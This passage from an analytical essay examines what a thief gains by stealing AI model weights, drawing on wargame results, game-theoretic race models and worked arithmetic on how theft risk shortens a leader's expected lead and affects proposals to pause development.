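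The thief would not make much money from the model either. Banerjee expects that a country like Russia could not match OpenAI's prices, because it has fewer chips and would have fewer customers to spread its costs over. Selling access would also expose the theft, because a developer can train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious service. A thief who wants to avoid retaliation therefore has good reason to keep the model for its own use.

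### When models do the research

These limits could matter less if the stolen model can do AI research. Banerjee gives the example of an unreleased model that makes its owner's research five times as fast. A thief that ran it privately could also speed up its own research and use the model to work out much of the know-how it had failed to steal. The model would still become obsolete, but it could help the thief build a successor first.

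Ord uses DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero to illustrate how this might work. The program started with only the rules of Go and played 25,000 games against itself, searching through thousands of possible continuations before each move. The developers then trained the underlying model to predict the results of this search, so that it could play better moves immediately. Combined with the same search, the improved model played better still and produced better training data, and the program repeated the process. Within 72 hours, it won 100 games to zero against an earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, the model played at about the level of a human professional even without search.

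If the same method worked for language models, developers could turn expensive thinking into abilities that cost little to use. That would reverse Ord's argument about running costs, because a thief would get the benefit of the thinking without paying for it. Ord stresses that the method might soon stop working, or might work only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

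A shortage of chips would still limit the thief, as it limits China in the AI 2027 scenario. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, argues that more computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that using models to do AI research will strengthen this effect.

A stolen model is therefore worth least when it is an ordinary commercial model that has been on sale for months, and most when it is unreleased and good at AI research. A company with a limited security budget should spend most of it on protecting unreleased models that are good at AI research.

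### How players behave in simulated races

There is little direct evidence of what governments would do if they were close to losing an AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) examines how people act when they play governments in a game called Intelligence Rising. Teams represent the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. They recruit researchers, choose what to develop, negotiate, and take secret actions. The organisers ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

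Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. In the late game, the side that was behind in AI research often had stronger cyber forces and could steal what it lacked. This sometimes worked even when companies and their governments defended themselves together. A theft in the final turn could change the whole game, and several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time.

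In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Interrupting the supply of chips slowed progress but did not stop it. Open war never improved the outcome, because it destroyed data centres and safety research and gave the survivors a reason to rush. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly. The organisers then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one broke the agreement.

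These results are better evidence of what players find tempting than of how often real states would do it. The rules give every team a cyber strength and make hacking a standard move, with success decided by dice. Players also risk nothing by attacking. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Still, players who were free to choose other strategies kept choosing theft, which suggests that a leader should not count on rivals' restraint.

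### What rivals know about each other

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman use a mathematical model to examine why a close race might be dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, the probability that it avoids disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins, but a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

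If two teams know each other's capabilities and care only about winning, a leader that is ahead by 0.6 can choose a safety level of 0.6, because a follower that took no precautions could only tie with it. If a theft cuts the lead to 0.1, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 90%.

If the theft is secret, however, the unsuspecting leader still chooses a safety level of 0.6, and a thief that knows this can win with a level just under 0.5. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster is about 50% instead of 90%. This fits Armstrong and his co-authors' surprising conclusion that the danger increases the more teams know about one another's capabilities. Their model leaves out much of a real race, though, because each team chooses its safety level only once and can't respond to what the others do.

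According to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also study how much teams invest in safety when their capabilities differ and they have incomplete information about those capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh's own model has two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

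At low risk, both firms race. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its plan). The equilibrium is instead pacing, in which the firms slow down to let safety research catch up. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, and much depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

Suppose, in a simplified version of their model, that racing together would make each firm's profits grow by 20% a year, while keeping pace with safety research would halve that growth. If the risk of disaster from racing is constant, both firms are better off if both keep pace once that risk exceeds 10% a year. Either might still be tempted to race while the other held back, so a risk above 10% doesn't guarantee restraint on its own.

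Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new capabilities for a while. The longer firms can hide them, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder pacing becomes. They don't model theft, but a secretly stolen model would be a hidden capability. Their conclusion about information is almost the opposite of Armstrong's, mainly because their firms can respond to each other, so a firm that sees its rival slow down can safely slow down too.

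*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is gloomier, with players racing however large the possible catastrophe is. Because a disaster would hit everyone, whoever caused it, a player that expects its rival to go ahead anyway has little reason to wait. Which model fits better probably depends on whether the United States and China can see each other slowing down and react in time. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the two countries, but the players in their model are companies that care only about profit.

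### Using a lead to slow down

A leader could use some of its lead to test its models more carefully or to wait for safety research. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI. It expects companies in a close race to release models without proper precautions and governments to avoid regulating them. It also thinks safety talks with China would go best if the United States and its allies negotiated from a strong position.

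Anthropic's plan for getting such a lead is to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese developers' access to American chips abroad and punish distillation. It does not discuss stolen weights, although a longer lead gives the leader more to lose from theft. If there is a 50% chance of a theft that would cut the lead to one month, a 12-month lead has an expected length of 6.5 months and a 24-month lead 12.5. Reducing the chance of theft by ten percentage points would add about half a month to the expected length of a six-month lead but more than two months to that of a 24-month lead.

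In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development to let safety work catch up. Other industry leaders supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the American government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Critics answered that government intervention could mainly protect the companies that already dominate the market. An older objection is that a rival will press ahead if one developer slows down.

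The force of that objection depends on the size and security of the lead. A leader six months ahead could stop for six months before an equally fast rival caught up, or for a year if the rival worked at half the leader's pace. After a theft, it could stop for only one or two months. A pause also makes theft more attractive, because the stolen model stays at the frontier for as long as the leader builds nothing better. Even at 2% a month, the chance of theft would reach about 22% over a year's pause. A company that intends to slow down should therefore secure its weights first.

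Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject racing for a lead at all. They say supporters of racing see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In their view, racing is not in a country's own interest, because it increases the risk of catastrophe, makes rivals more likely to race too, and may bring smaller benefits than supporters think.

Their last point also weakens Anthropic's plan if a longer lead provokes more theft. If, for example, the chance of theft were 25% with a six-month lead and rose in proportion to the lead, it would be 50% at 12 months and 75% at 18. If a theft left the leader one month ahead, the expected lead would be 4.75, 6.5 and 5.25 months respectively. In this example, extending the lead beyond about a year would reduce the expected lead. The real relationship is unknown, and better security would allow a longer lead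 before extending it became counterproductive.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues became more worried that an AI race could lead to war after running the game Intelligence Rising. They now think an agreement that guarantees the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments is critical to a good outcome. If China believed such a guarantee, it would have less reason to steal or sabotage American AI, and the United States could slow down with a smaller lead. But players in the game usually broke agreements to slow down, so a leader that relied on such an agreement would still need to protect its model weights.
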